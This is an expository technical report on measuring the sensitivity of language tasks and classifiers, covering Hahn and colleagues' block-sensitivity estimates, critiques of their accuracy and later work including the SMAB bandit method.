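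In the second review, "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", they replaced "funny". The rest of the sentence fits a complaint as well as praise, and the ten replacements received very different scores.

| Replacement | Times drawn | Score |
|---|---|---|
| bleak | 1 | −1 |
| small | 1 | −1 |
| accurate | 2 | −0.2 |
| sexy | 1 | 0.13 |
| true | 1 | 0.5 |
| beautiful | 1 | 0.9 |
| funny | 2 | 1 |
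| honest | 1 | 1 |

The ten scores add up to 2.13, so their mean is 0.213. Their squares add up to 6.157, for a mean of 0.616. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

$$0.616-0.213^2\approx 0.57.$$

Hahn and colleagues report 0.58, probably because they used unrounded scores. Dividing by nine instead of ten, the usual correction when estimating a variance from a sample, would give 0.63. The word "funny" appears twice among its own replacements because the distribution also includes the original text.

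The zero for "gorgeous" reflects only likely replacements. An adversary could write "boring" instead, which might well flip the label, but that sentence is so improbable that it adds almost nothing to the variance.

### Changing whole phrases

Single words miss something else in the first review. As long as two adjectives of praise remain, any likely replacement for the third is praise as well. Replacing the whole phrase at once removes that constraint, and the review can then turn unfavourable. The same thing happened with the pairs of bits that cause a flip only when they change together. Hahn and colleagues therefore divide the text into non-overlapping blocks, add up the subset sensitivities of the blocks, and choose the division that gives the largest total:

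$$bs(f,x)=\max_{P_1,\dots,P_k}\ \sum_{i=1}^k s(f,x,P_i).$$

The blocks $P_1,\dots,P_k$ partition the positions, and $k$ is not fixed. Each word can be its own block, so block sensitivity is never smaller than sensitivity. Splitting words into smaller pieces, even single characters, cannot lower block sensitivity, because every grouping of whole words into blocks is still allowed.

This quantity shares its name with Nisan's block sensitivity but can take a different value. For the earlier four-bit function, which is true only on 1100 and 0011, Nisan's count at the input 0000 is 2. If all bits are uniformly random, resampling the first two bits produces 1100 one time in four, which gives a variance of $4\cdot\frac14\cdot\frac34=0.75$. The last two bits add another 0.75, and the total of 1.5 is the highest that any division into blocks gives. On Boolean functions, the version for language never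 exceeds Nisan's count, because each block adds at most 1. It is lower when only some of the changes to a block flip the output.

The first review has a block sensitivity of 0.93, with only one sensitive group detected, its three adjectives. One replacement turned the sentence into "a farce of ideas squanders this movie". The second review has a block sensitivity of 1.88, from three separate groups. Changing either "funny" to "bleak" or "behavior" to "movies" flips the label. The third group consists of the words on either side of "funny", and one replacement for it gave "Not a funny story, just bad behavior". The total is below 3 because the replacements in a group do not split evenly between favourable and unfavourable.

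The average block sensitivity of a task is the mean over texts drawn from $\Pi$:

$$\widehat{bs}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\Pi}\big[bs(f,x)\big].$$

This figure takes a maximum only over ways of dividing the text. It averages over replacements and texts, so it is conceptually much closer to average sensitivity than to maximum sensitivity.

### The estimation procedure

For a real task, nobody has a formula for $\Pi$ or a complete table of correct answers. Hahn and colleagues substitute a trained model for each. The generator is XLNet, a language model that can fill gaps in any order using the words on both sides. They repeated the estimates with a second such model, u-PMLM. The correct answers come from RoBERTa, a language model that they trained further on each task and that came close to human accuracy or exceeded it on the harder tasks. For one text of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words),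 the procedure is as follows:

1. List candidate groups of positions: every run of one to eight adjacent tokens, and every combination of the seven pieces that result from cutting the text into sevenths.
2. Have the generator write ten replacements for each group.
3. Score every resulting text with RoBERTa and take the variance of the ten scores.
4. Choose the non-overlapping groups whose variances have the largest sum.

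There are at most $8n$ runs and $2^7=128$ combinations of sevenths. For tasks about the grammatical role of one word, Hahn and colleagues add every subset of a seven-token window around it, which is another 128. The total is then at most $8n+256$ groups, instead of $2^n$. For a classification task with a text of 20 tokens, the limit is 288 groups instead of about a million. At 10 generated versions per group, one text requires up to 2,880 versions. Hahn and colleagues used at least 150 texts per task, which would require over 400,000 versions at that length. This amount of computation is one reason to look for less demanding methods that handle only single words.

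Leaving out groups can only lower the maximum, so apart from sampling error the result is a lower bound on block sensitivity. The combinations of sevenths are useful because the tokens in a sensitive group are not always adjacent. In the second film review, the group around "funny" skips the word in the middle, so it is not a single run of tokens.

A replacement must have as many tokens as the words it replaces, so the text's length in tokens stays the same. For tasks with short inputs, Hahn and colleagues also trained XLNet further on the task's texts, which made the replacements more typical and raised the estimates slightly. They did this mainly for tasks they expected to have low sensitivity, so the extra training probably made the gap between easy and hard tasks look smaller than it is.

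For tasks with more than two classes, Hahn and colleagues give each class its own score, compute the subset sensitivity for each class, and keep the largest sensitivity.

None of these steps uses the classifier's weights or gradients, so the procedure also works for a black-box model that returns a score or a label, as long as a suitable generator is available. In that case it estimates the sensitivity of the model. Hahn and colleagues wanted the sensitivity of the task, so their estimate depends on how accurate RoBERTa's predictions are on the generated texts, which they checked against human labels.

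### What averaging models can compute

A theorem connects block sensitivity to difficulty. Many older language classifiers look at a few neighbouring words at a time, turn each window of words into a vector (a list of numbers), average the vectors, and compute the output from the average:

$$f(x)=h\Big(\frac1n\sum_i f_i(x_i,\dots,x_{i+k-1})\Big).$$

Here each $f_i$ turns a window of $k$ words into a vector of length at most $C$. The function $h$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$, which means that two averages a distance $d$ apart give outputs at most $Ld$ apart. Proposition 1 of Hahn and colleagues states that for every text $x$, however long,

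$$bs(f,x)\le 2L^2C^2k^2.$$

The family includes models that average word embeddings (vectors representing individual words), where $k=1$. It also includes convolutional networks that average their outputs, where $k$ is the filter width, and log-linear models that count short word sequences, where $k$ is the sequence length.

The proof follows a change through the average. Each word lies in at most $k$ windows, so changing the words in a block $P$ alters at most $k|P|$ of the vectors, where $|P|$ is the number of words in the block. The altered vectors contribute at most $Ck|P|/n$ to the average both before and after the change. The average therefore moves by at most twice that amount, and the output by at most $2LCk|P|/n$. A variance is half the mean squared difference between two independent draws, which gives

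$$s(f,x,P)\le\tfrac12\Big(\frac{2LCk|P|}{n}\Big)^2=2L^2C^2k^2\,\frac{|P|^2}{n^2}.$$

The block sizes add up to $n$, so their squares add up to at most $n^2$. When we sum over the blocks, the length of the text cancels, which gives the bound.

The squared block sizes add up to $n^2$ only when a single block covers the whole text. If every word is its own block, they add up to $n$, and the total sensitivity is at most $2L^2C^2k^2/n$. With fixed constants, an averaging model's sensitivity to single words therefore shrinks as texts get longer, but its sensitivity to a rewrite of the whole text may not shrink.

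The bound limits the sensitivity of the score, but the label derived from the score can be far more sensitive. For example, if the score is the average of 101 bits with values of ±1, all three constants are 1, so its block sensitivity is at most 2. Rounding this score to +1 or −1 gives the majority function, which has a sensitivity of 51 when the vote is as close as possible. To produce majority directly, $h$ would have to rise from −1 to +1 between averages of −1/101 and 1/101. $L$ would then be at least 101 and the bound would exceed 20,000, although no function of 101 bits can have a block sensitivity above 101. The proposition therefore restricts a trained classifier only if training keeps its weights small and its output function smooth.

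No such bound exists for an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and updates an internal memory. It can compute parity because it only has to store whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. Hahn and colleagues show by experiment that LSTMs nonetheless tend towards functions with low sensitivity. They first built functions of seven bits from LSTMs with random weights, choosing the cut-off between the two labels to balance them as evenly as possible, because lopsided outputs lower sensitivity by themselves. These functions had consistently lower average block sensitivities than functions drawn uniformly at random, whose averages are close to 4.5.

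They then trained LSTMs on random functions of 7, 10 and 15 bits, setting each function's average sensitivity by choosing the degrees of its Fourier terms. The networks learned low-sensitivity functions perfectly, but on high-sensitivity functions they did little better than chance after 100,000 training steps. Because the training and test inputs came from the same complete set of strings, the networks had failed to fit the function, a more basic problem than failing to generalise to new inputs.

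Hahn and colleagues cite a proof that the sensitivity of transformers, the architecture behind RoBERTa and today's large language models, stays bounded as the input grows. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) points out that such bounds predict too much difficulty. They suggest that even copying the first bit of a string should be hard, but transformers learn to do that well, and standard components such as layer normalisation get around the bounds. The paper proposes instead that a transformer can compute a highly sensitive function only with very precise weights. On long inputs, a tiny change to those weights tends to make the function much less sensitive. Theorists have not settled the question. Kövér and colleagues predict from a theorem about random transformers that copying the first bit should be effectively unlearnable, but their theorem applies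 to sufficiently long inputs, and the successful experiments may have used shorter ones.

### Results on 15 tasks

Hahn and colleagues count 15 tasks, though counting every dataset and parsing question separately gives 18. Nine come from GLUE, a set of tests that its creators designed to require real understanding of language. The table sorts the tasks by average block sensitivity with XLNet as the generator.

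| Tasks | Estimated block sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews and of customer reviews, subjectivity, polarity of opinions | Low, with most texts below 3 |
| GLUE: film-review sentiment (SST-2), similarity of sentences (STS-B), duplicate questions (QQP) | Very similar to the row above |
| Parsing: part of speech of a word, its grammatical relation | Comparable to the rows above |
| Choosing "himself" or "themselves" (two datasets) | Slightly higher, with no very low values |
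| Parsing: position of the word that a given word depends on | Higher |
| GLUE: acceptability of sentences (CoLA), entailment (MNLI), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | Substantially higher than the simple classification tasks |
| GLUE: entailment (RTE), paraphrase (MRPC), reference of pronouns (WSC) | Highest |

RoBERTa supplied the answers for most of these tasks. A dependency parser called Stanza answered the parsing questions, and GPT-2 chose the pronouns.

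The differences between the parsing questions make sense because changing the words between a verb and its object usually preserves their grammatical relation. It can, however, alter the distance between them, which is the answer to the position question.

An RTE item illustrates a high score. The task is to decide whether one passage, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. Here the premise reports that Sculley and other Apple executives attacked Steve Jobs, who resigned from the company a few weeks later, and the hypothesis is "Steve Jobs worked for Apple". The models found five separate groups of words, and replacing any one of them can make the implication fail. Two are in the premise, where replacing Jobs with "Chris Cook" is enough. The other three are the name, the verb and the company, which make up the whole hypothesis. Almost every part of this hypothesis is necessary, whereas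 a favourable film review often repeats its verdict in several words.

Hahn and colleagues found that text length does not explain the differences in block sensitivity between tasks, even though longer texts allow more blocks. On the simple classification tasks, block sensitivity rises steeply for very short texts and then levels off. It keeps rising with length on CoLA, which also consists of short sentences, and on the GLUE and parsing tasks as groups. The pronoun tasks have short sentences but high sensitivity for their length. If an averaging model with moderate constants could do the simple tasks, their sensitivity would be expected to level off, because the bound in Proposition 1 does not grow with text length.

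The main test of the theory compares block sensitivity with the success of three models. Hahn and colleagues measured success by error reduction, the percentage of mistakes a model avoids compared with always giving the most common answer. The simplest model averages word embeddings, as in Proposition 1 with $k=1$. The next is an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, without pretraining, and the third is RoBERTa.

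| Correlation of average block sensitivity with error reduction | Averaged word embeddings | LSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet as generator | −0.71 | −0.82 | −0.05 |
| u-PMLM as generator | −0.66 | −0.76 | −0.07 |

The more sensitive the task, the less the two simple models improve on always giving the most common answer. For the LSTM, the correlation is −0.82, so sensitivity accounts for about two thirds of the variation in its success between tasks. Label balance, a possible alternative explanation, showed little association with either model's success. The number of tasks is small, though, and Hahn and colleagues did not measure every point. They inferred from the design of the pronoun tasks that averaged embeddings would do no better than chance on them.

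RoBERTa's success on a task shows no association with the task's sensitivity, but sensitivity may still matter for pretrained models. The method needs a classifier that does well on the task, so Hahn and colleagues could not include tasks on which RoBERTa fails, where a relationship might have appeared.

Within a single task, sensitivity does predict RoBERTa's mistakes. On 445 film-review sentences, all three models were less accurate where block sensitivity was higher, though RoBERTa did better than the others on sensitive sentences. Sentence length did not predict accuracy for any of them. For the model using averaged embeddings, block sensitivity predicted accuracy better than the sum over single words, which supports measuring sensitivity over groups of words. Sensitive sentences tended to mix praise and criticism. In the "painfully funny ode" sentence, human annotators labelled three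 phrases as favourable and five as unfavourable, whereas they labelled no phrase in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as unfavourable.

Hahn and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps because it makes high-sensitivity functions learnable from a modest number of examples. They conjecture that a pretrained model has already learned highly sensitive operations that are useful for language in general, so a new task needs only a simple, low-sensitivity classifier on top. The correlations are consistent with this conjecture, but no experiment in the paper tests it directly.

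### Task sensitivity and adversarial brittleness

High block sensitivity on RTE is not evidence that models are fragile on that task, because some edits change the correct answer. For example, if "Google" replaces "Apple" in the hypothesis about Steve Jobs, a model that keeps its old answer is wrong.

Hahn and colleagues distinguish task sensitivity from adversarial brittleness in a model. A model is brittle at a text if its output changes on even one neighbouring text that has the same correct answer, and that neighbour may be a string that would never occur in the task. Task sensitivity is high only if the correct answer changes on many neighbouring texts that are all plausible for the task.

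The average block sensitivity of a task does not show how robust a particular model is. A sentiment task may have low sensitivity while a model of it changes its prediction because of a typo. Even if an entailment task has high sensitivity, a model could respond correctly to every relevant change and ignore every irrelevant one.

The estimates can mix the sensitivity of the task with that of RoBERTa, which supplies the labels. If an irrelevant change to the text flips RoBERTa's answer, the measured sensitivity of the task goes up. With human labels, the values for RTE were somewhat lower, but RTE remained clearly more sensitive than SST-2.

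Flaws in a dataset can instead lower the measured sensitivity. Models often exploit accidental clues, such as a word that happens to occur with one answer in the training data. Hahn and colleagues expect such clues to lower task sensitivity because they make the correct label easier to predict from single words. If one of the two passages in an entailment item reveals the answer, plausible changes to the other are less likely to alter it. A low value may therefore come from a badly built dataset rather than an easy problem. Hahn and colleagues suggest designing harder tests by making sensitivity as high as possible.

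### Use since 2021

The language models in these experiments date from 2019 and 2020, and few people would now choose averaged embeddings or an LSTM without pretraining for such tasks. Later researchers have mostly applied the measure to pretrained models, for which the 2021 results gave the weakest evidence that it predicts difficulty.

Zhao, Murty and Manning (2022), in *On Measuring the Intrinsic Few-Shot Hardness of Datasets*, asked which datasets a pretrained model can learn from 64 examples per label. They found that different training methods largely agree on which datasets are hard. Across 28 datasets, sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.06 with this shared difficulty. Their own measure, the average distance from a test text to the nearest training text with the same label, takes much less compute and had a correlation of 0.47. The low correlation for sensitivity is consistent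 with the lack of one for RoBERTa. The comparison may not be exact, though, because Zhao and colleagues describe sensitivity as the number of tokens one must change to alter a prediction, not as a sum of variances over blocks.

In *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023) applied the method to models that receive their task as a written prompt. They generated replacements with the 2021 code, but instead of the variance they used a simpler formula, the share of predictions that differ from the most common one. If eight of eleven predictions agree, the sensitivity is 3/11, or 0.27. This is a model sensitivity because it uses the tested model's own answers. Over six models and up to eight prompts, it had a correlation of −0.88 with accuracy, so they proposed it as a way to judge a model without using correct answers.

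That correlation should be treated with some caution. Two of the prompts contained the correct answer for the original sentence and kept that answer when the sentence changed. With one of them, GPT-JT's sensitivity on film reviews fell from 28 per cent to 0.25 per cent. A model that copies the supplied answer looks perfectly stable and accurate, so these prompts probably strengthen the correlation, although two of the six models did badly on them. The generator was also unreliable on one dataset of common-sense questions, where Lu and colleagues judged 44 of 223 generated questions to be noisy. For example, a question about where to find a hamburger became a string of fragments.

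Others have used the idea without the sampling procedure to explain why particular problems are hard. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) applies it to a graph-search task in which changing the single word of the query that names the target changes the entire answer.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared sensitivity with six other theories of which tasks are hard for transformers. Sensitivity is the only one of the seven that concerns what a model can learn from data, while the others concern what some setting of its weights could compute. In the experiments, small transformers failed on parity even on the examples they had trained on, which points to a difficulty in training. But no single theory accounted for all the successes and failures, and predictions that a task would be hard were much more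 accurate than predictions that it would be easy. Pretrained language models also behaved differently from small transformers trained from scratch, so a theory of pretrained models would have to account for their data and training as well as their architecture.

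## How well the block sensitivity estimates hold up

Nobody knows the true block sensitivity of a language task, so the estimates for the 15 tasks cannot be checked against it directly. In *SMAB*, Pandey, Vashistha and colleagues (2025) point out the same problem for single words. Hahn and colleagues instead tested their procedure piece by piece. They compared two generators, enlarged the set of candidate groups, replaced RoBERTa's labels with human ones, and asked people to find label-flipping edits without help from a model. The procedure computes hundreds of variances from ten replacements each and picks out the highest, some of which are high only by chance. The tests above do not isolate the resulting error.

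### The generator

Average block sensitivities estimated with XLNet and u-PMLM correlate at 0.87 across the tasks. With fewer than twenty tasks, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from roughly 0.65 to 0.95. The main finding, that simple models do worse on sensitive tasks, holds with either generator. Hahn and colleagues also report qualitatively identical results from both on individual film reviews.

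A correlation shows whether two sets of estimates rise and fall together, not whether they agree in size, so it would be the same if one generator had doubled every estimate. It also cannot reveal errors that both sets share, and they could share some because both were made with RoBERTa's labels, the same kinds of groups and ten replacements per group.

A more direct test of a generator is whether people can make sense of what it writes. Annotators who labelled some of XLNet's versions chose "makes no sense" 18 per cent of the time for film reviews, 11 per cent after XLNet had trained further on film reviews, and 12 per cent for RTE, the entailment task. The same code can do worse on other material. Lu and colleagues found that some of the noisy common-sense questions were gibberish and others were the original question with stray symbols in front, such as "///Janet was watching the film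 because she liked what?" A flip on that version would be evidence of how well the model tolerates typing errors, not of anything about the task.

Nonsensical replacements can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose no sensible replacement for a group changes the label, but 12 per cent of the versions are nonsense and RoBERTa gives all of them the opposite label. The group's variance is then $4\cdot0.12\cdot0.88=0.42$ instead of 0. This is a particular risk on RTE, where a garbled premise seldom implies anything and so tends to change "entails" to "does not entail". If the original label was already "does not entail", nonsense will usually leave it unchanged, which makes real label changes a smaller share of the versions and can lower the estimate.

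Garbled versions of the film reviews are probably not the main source of the measured sensitivity. Further training reduced the share of garbled versions but slightly raised the estimates. If garbled versions had caused most of the flips, the estimates should have fallen.

### The restricted search

Hahn and colleagues tested how much the restricted search lowers the estimates on 20 film reviews of 8 to 11 words, short enough to try every possible group. The full search covered up to 2,048 groups per review and the restricted one up to 216. The average estimate was 1.59 with the full search and 1.35 with the restricted one, a drop of 15 per cent. The order of the reviews hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two sets of estimates. Even a search of single words only, at most 11 groups per review, gave estimates that had a correlation of 0.81 with those from the full search.

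This is good evidence for short reviews, but the restricted search covers a much smaller share of the possible groups in longer texts. It tries about a tenth of them for an 11-word text and at most 528 out of about $10^{15}$ for a 50-token text. Most of the omitted groups may not matter. However, the groups that can join distant words also become coarser, because each seventh of a 50-token text contains about seven tokens. If two words 30 tokens apart have to change together to flip the label, the search can combine them only by including the words around them, which other groups then can't use. The search therefore probably underestimates block sensitivity more for long texts, and nobody can run the full search on those texts to check.

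### Human labels in place of RoBERTa's

RoBERTa is accurate on ordinary film reviews and entailment items, but the generator's altered versions of them may be unlike anything in RoBERTa's training data. If RoBERTa mislabels many of these versions, the high sensitivity estimate for RTE could reflect the model's brittleness rather than the task's sensitivity.

To test the estimates, Hahn and colleagues took 60 film reviews and 30 RTE items. They kept the groups that the procedure had chosen for each text and used six of the versions XLNet had generated for each group. Two or three people without special training labelled each version. The researchers then recomputed block sensitivity from the average human labels.

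| | Film reviews | Film reviews, XLNet trained further | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Makes no sense" responses | 18% | 11% | 12% |
| RoBERTa agrees with the most common human label | 80% | 85% | 72% |
| A single annotator agrees with the most common human label | 87% | 92% | 79% |
| Correlation between sensitivity from RoBERTa's labels and from human labels | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

RoBERTa is seven points below a single annotator in all three columns. The comparison probably favors the annotators, because with only two or three of them, each person's own answer helps decide the most common label. So RoBERTa's errors on the generated versions are not much more frequent than one person's, and they don't change the ranking of texts much. With human labels, block sensitivity is still higher on RTE than on film reviews, by about 1.3.

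The human estimates for RTE are lower than RoBERTa's, which could mean that some of RoBERTa's flips are mistakes. But averaging the annotators' labels also lowers the variance. If two annotators disagree about a version, its average label is 0, whereas a confident classifier gives a score close to −1 or +1. Annotators disagreed most on RTE, so averaging would have lowered its estimates the most, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from mistakes by RoBERTa.

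The human labels also cannot reveal sensitivity that the models missed. People labelled only versions that XLNet had written, for groups that the procedure had selected using RoBERTa's scores. If changing some other group would flip the correct answer but RoBERTa's scores did not show this, the annotators never saw that change.

### A labelling model that is too weak

Hahn and colleagues also tried a worse labelling model, a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads in both directions) without pretraining. On RTE it is no more accurate than guessing, and the block sensitivity estimated with it was about 0.5 for every text, lower than the 0.93 for "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", a review they chose as an example of low sensitivity. Estimates from this model would therefore place RTE among the least sensitive tasks, although it is one of the most sensitive.

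The BiLSTM does better on film reviews, but its estimates still had a correlation of only 0.36 with RoBERTa's on the reviews it labelled correctly. On the reviews it mislabelled, which tend to be more sensitive, the correlation was 0.15, too low to distinguish from zero.

A labelling model lowers the estimate if it ignores relevant changes and raises it if it reacts to irrelevant ones. The figure of 0.5 is wrong as an estimate of the task's sensitivity, but it may be a correct measurement of the BiLSTM itself, which responds little to its input. If no available model can do a task, a low estimate may only mean that the labelling model has not learned it.

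### Edits that people found

The second human experiment did not use the generator, the labelling model or the list of candidate groups. Thirty people each worked on 30 texts, either film reviews or RTE items. They clicked on words and typed replacements to change the label. They could then look for another way to change it, using none of the words they had already selected. Everyone had to make at least one edit per text and received a bonus for each additional one. On RTE they could edit only the premise, because the same change is often possible in both passages.

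Hahn and colleagues analysed the counts with a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, and allowed for differences between people and between texts. The regression's coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so a coefficient of $\beta$ multiplies the expected number of edits by $e^\beta$.

| Predictor | Coefficient (standard error) | Effect on the number of edits |
|---|---|---|
| One more unit of estimated block sensitivity | 0.061 (0.02) | 6% more |
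| RTE instead of film reviews | 0.39 (0.097) | 48% more |
| One more unit of text length | −0.0015 (0.002) | No clear effect |

The first two effects are statistically significant (p = 0.0023 and p = 0.00006). People found more separate edits in the texts that the models had rated as more sensitive, and more in RTE than in film reviews, even though they could change only half of each RTE item. Text length does not explain this.

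The effect of estimated sensitivity is small, however. The "painfully funny ode" review has twice the estimated block sensitivity of the "gorgeous" one, 1.88 against 0.93, but the regression predicts only about 6 per cent more edits for it. This is partly because the required first edit, the bonus and an example with three edits all encouraged people to find several edits in every text. People could also write improbable replacements, which hardly affect the variance, so their counts are closer to Nisan's block sensitivity. Random error in the estimates would also flatten the relationship. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the differences between texts but is weak evidence of their size.

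### Choosing the highest of many noisy variances

The procedure chooses how to divide a text by maximising over estimates of the groups' variances, so a group can be chosen because its ten replacements happened to split evenly. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Van Hasselt (2013) proves in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that the highest of several unbiased estimates is, on average, at least as high as the highest true value, and strictly higher whenever a truly best candidate can fail to get the highest estimate. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) explain in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that the bias is worst when there are many close competitors.

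Overlapping groups of words often have similar variances. How much this matters in the 2021 data is unknown, but an example invented for this report shows that the effect can be large. Suppose the label of a long text depends on a single word, and replacing that word flips the label from +1 to −1 with probability 0.1, whatever happens to the words around it. Every group containing the word then has a variance of $4\cdot0.1\cdot0.9=0.36$, and every other group has a variance of 0. Any division of the text puts the word in exactly one group, so the true block sensitivity is 0.36.

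If each word is one token, 36 runs of one to eight tokens contain the decisive word: one run of length one, two of length two, and so on up to eight of length eight. The procedure draws ten replacements for each run. On average one of the ten flips the label, but for some runs three or four do, which gives a variance of 0.84 or 0.96. The procedure then picks the run with the highest variance. The table gives the average of this highest variance, with each variance computed by dividing by ten, for this case and two other flip probabilities.

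| Chance that a replacement flips the label | True block sensitivity | Average estimate from one run | Average estimate from the best of 36 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Dividing by ten instead of nine makes each estimate 10 per cent too low, but when flips are rare, taking the largest of 36 estimates more than offsets this. Estimates at the top of the scale cannot rise further, because the variance of scores between −1 and 1 cannot exceed 1. The bias therefore raises the estimates for insensitive texts more than those for sensitive ones, which makes the texts look more alike. The three cases in the table stay in the same order, but the largest true value is about thirteen times the smallest, while the largest estimate is only about twice the smallest. Where no replacement ever flips the label, every estimate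 is 0 and there is no bias.

This also complicates the test of the restricted search, because the full search has more groups to choose from and so more chances to find a variance that is too high. In an 11-word text, 1,024 groups contain any given word. With a flip probability of 0.1, the highest variance estimated among them would average 0.99, although the true value is still 0.36. Some of the difference between 1.59 and 1.35 may therefore be extra noise rather than sensitivity that the restricted search missed. For the same reason, the restricted estimate is not a reliable lower bound when each variance comes from only ten replacements.

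Using more replacements reduces the overestimate only slowly. In the example with a flip probability of 0.1, a hundred replacements per run would still give an average of 0.56. It takes less computation to choose the groups with one set of replacements and then compute the variances of only the chosen groups from a new set. For a text of 20 tokens with five chosen groups, this adds 50 versions to the 2,880 that the procedure may already require. The average result in the example is then exactly 0.36, provided that the variances are computed by dividing by nine rather than ten.

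Estimating the winning groups' value again with new replacements tends to underestimate the highest true value. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes that value from the winner's own true value. New replacements give an unbiased estimate of the winner's value, which is lower than the highest value if the wrong groups won. Van Hasselt proves that such estimates are never too high on average, but also that they can be further from the truth than the ones they replace. For block sensitivity, underestimating is less of a problem, because the average result would then actually be a lower bound.

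The six versions per group in the first human experiment could have served this purpose if XLNet had generated them after the groups were chosen, but Hahn and colleagues do not say whether it did. They report the correlation with human labels but not whether the average fell.

### Ranking texts and tasks

The tests support using block sensitivity to rank short film reviews. The order is nearly the same with more groups and similar with human labels, and edits made by people show the same trend. The tests also support ranking tasks that differ widely in sensitivity. RTE is more sensitive than film-review sentiment in every test except the one that uses a BiLSTM, which cannot do RTE.

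Tasks with similar values are harder to rank. Human labels cover only two tasks, from opposite ends of the range, and the procedure differs somewhat between the others. For parsing, Hahn and colleagues tried extra candidate groups, so the estimate is more likely to be high by chance. For parsing and for WSC, a pronoun task from a related set of tests, SuperGLUE, they used labels instead of continuous scores. If half of the replacements score 0.2 and half −0.2, the variance is 0.04, but rounding these scores to labels of 1 and −1 raises it to 1. WSC is one of the three most sensitive tasks, and some of its lead over tasks with continuous scores may come from using labels.

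The absolute values are less reliable. A block sensitivity of 1.88 does not mean that a review has about two places where a change would flip the label. The restricted search makes the estimate too low, the choice among noisy variances makes it too high, and the generator and the labelling model can do either. Nobody has measured all of these errors on the same texts, so it is unknown whether the estimate is too high or too low overall. Two figures are comparable only if they were computed with the same generator, number of replacements, candidate groups and formula. Lu and colleagues, for example, use a simpler formula, so their sensitivities are on a different scale.

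A new generator needs its own tests, even if it produces better text than XLNet, because the variance depends on how often each replacement appears. A generator that always picks the most predictable word will make a text look less sensitive than it is, and one that favours contrasting words will make it look more sensitive. Having people label a few dozen texts, as was done in 2021, would catch nonsense and labelling errors but not replacements that appear too often or too rarely.

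The evidence for long texts is mostly indirect. Longer texts have room for more groups, and the estimate for each group can be too high by chance, so some of the rise in sensitivity with length on the GLUE tasks may be an artefact. These errors are unlikely to explain all of the rise, because sensitivity levelled off on the simple classification tasks under the same procedure. But they arise only when there are some real flips, so they could exaggerate an existing rise.

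## Estimating the sensitivity of single words with a bandit algorithm

Block sensitivity takes a lot of computation to estimate, mainly because of the search for groups of words. Pandey and colleagues instead estimate how much each single word matters to a classifier across a whole dataset. Their method, SMAB (Sensitivity-based Multi-Armed Bandit), uses only the labels the classifier predicts, so it works with black-box access and without correct labels. It estimates the sensitivity of the model, whereas Hahn and colleagues wanted to estimate the sensitivity of the task.

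SMAB uses a local and a global sensitivity for each word. Local sensitivity describes how easily replacing the word flips the label in particular sentences. Global sensitivity combines the local values over many trials and is meant to describe the word in general, much as the influence of a bit describes that bit over all inputs.

### What a bandit algorithm does

In the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player faces several machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts and chooses which one to play next based on the results so far. Always playing the current leader risks missing a better arm, but splitting $n$ turns evenly among $K$ arms gives each one $n/K$ turns, which wastes turns on poor arms. A good bandit algorithm soon concentrates on the better arms, and *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) notes that the upper confidence bound method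 (UCB) does this.

UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average and plays the arm with the highest total. In the usual version, an arm with average $\bar x$ after $N$ plays, out of $t$ plays in all, has the total

$$\bar x+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N}}.$$

Thompson sampling instead keeps a probability distribution for each arm's true average, draws one number from each distribution, and plays the arm with the highest draw. In an example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), it would play the arm with the best record 82 per cent of the time and a barely tested arm the other 18 per cent.

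In SMAB, each word is an arm and its sensitivity is the reward. The algorithm is meant to find the sensitive words without using many queries on the rest.

### The algorithm step by step

Pandey and colleagues first remove web addresses and stopwords (very common words such as "the") and reduce the remaining words to their dictionary forms. These words are the outer arms. The inner arms of a word are the sentences that contain it. Each word gets a random starting value, and the algorithm then repeats the following steps 200,000 times:

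1. Choose a word by Thompson sampling or UCB.
2. In every sentence containing the word, replace it with ten suggestions from a masked language model, which fills in a hidden word from its context. Discard suggestions that repeat the original word.
3. Label the new sentences with the classifier. A sentence's reward is the share of its replacements that flip the label.
4. Take the reward $r_1$ of a randomly chosen sentence and the highest reward $r_2$ of any sentence, and compute the local value $L=0.9\,r_1+0.1\,r_2$.
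5. If $L$ is above zero, set it to 1.
6. Update the word's global value $G$, where $N$ is the number of visits to the word, including this one:

$$G_{\text{new}}=\frac{N\,G_{\text{old}}+L}{N+1}.$$

The global value is therefore the average of the starting value and all the local values so far. Suppose a word starts at 0.30 and occurs in three sentences. On the first visit, two of the ten replacements in one sentence flip the label, but the random choice falls on another sentence. On the second visit, no replacement flips the label. On the third, one replacement flips the label, and the random choice falls on the sentence containing that replacement.

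| Visit | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $L$ from the formula | $L$ after step 5 | New global value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1 | (1 × 0.30 + 1)/2 = 0.65 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (2 × 0.65 + 0)/3 = 0.433 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | (3 × 0.433 + 1)/4 = 0.575 |

Only three of the 90 replacements (3.3 per cent) flipped the label, but the global value is 0.575. Without step 5 it would be 0.105, and most of that would come from the starting value.

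### What the global value measures

Step 5 makes the weights in step 4 irrelevant. The highest reward is above zero whenever any replacement in any sentence flips the label, so $L$ becomes 1 in exactly those cases. The global value therefore reflects how often at least one flip occurs during a visit, rather than how many replacements flip the label. If a classifier's answers vary at random, one random change of label is enough to make $L$ equal 1.

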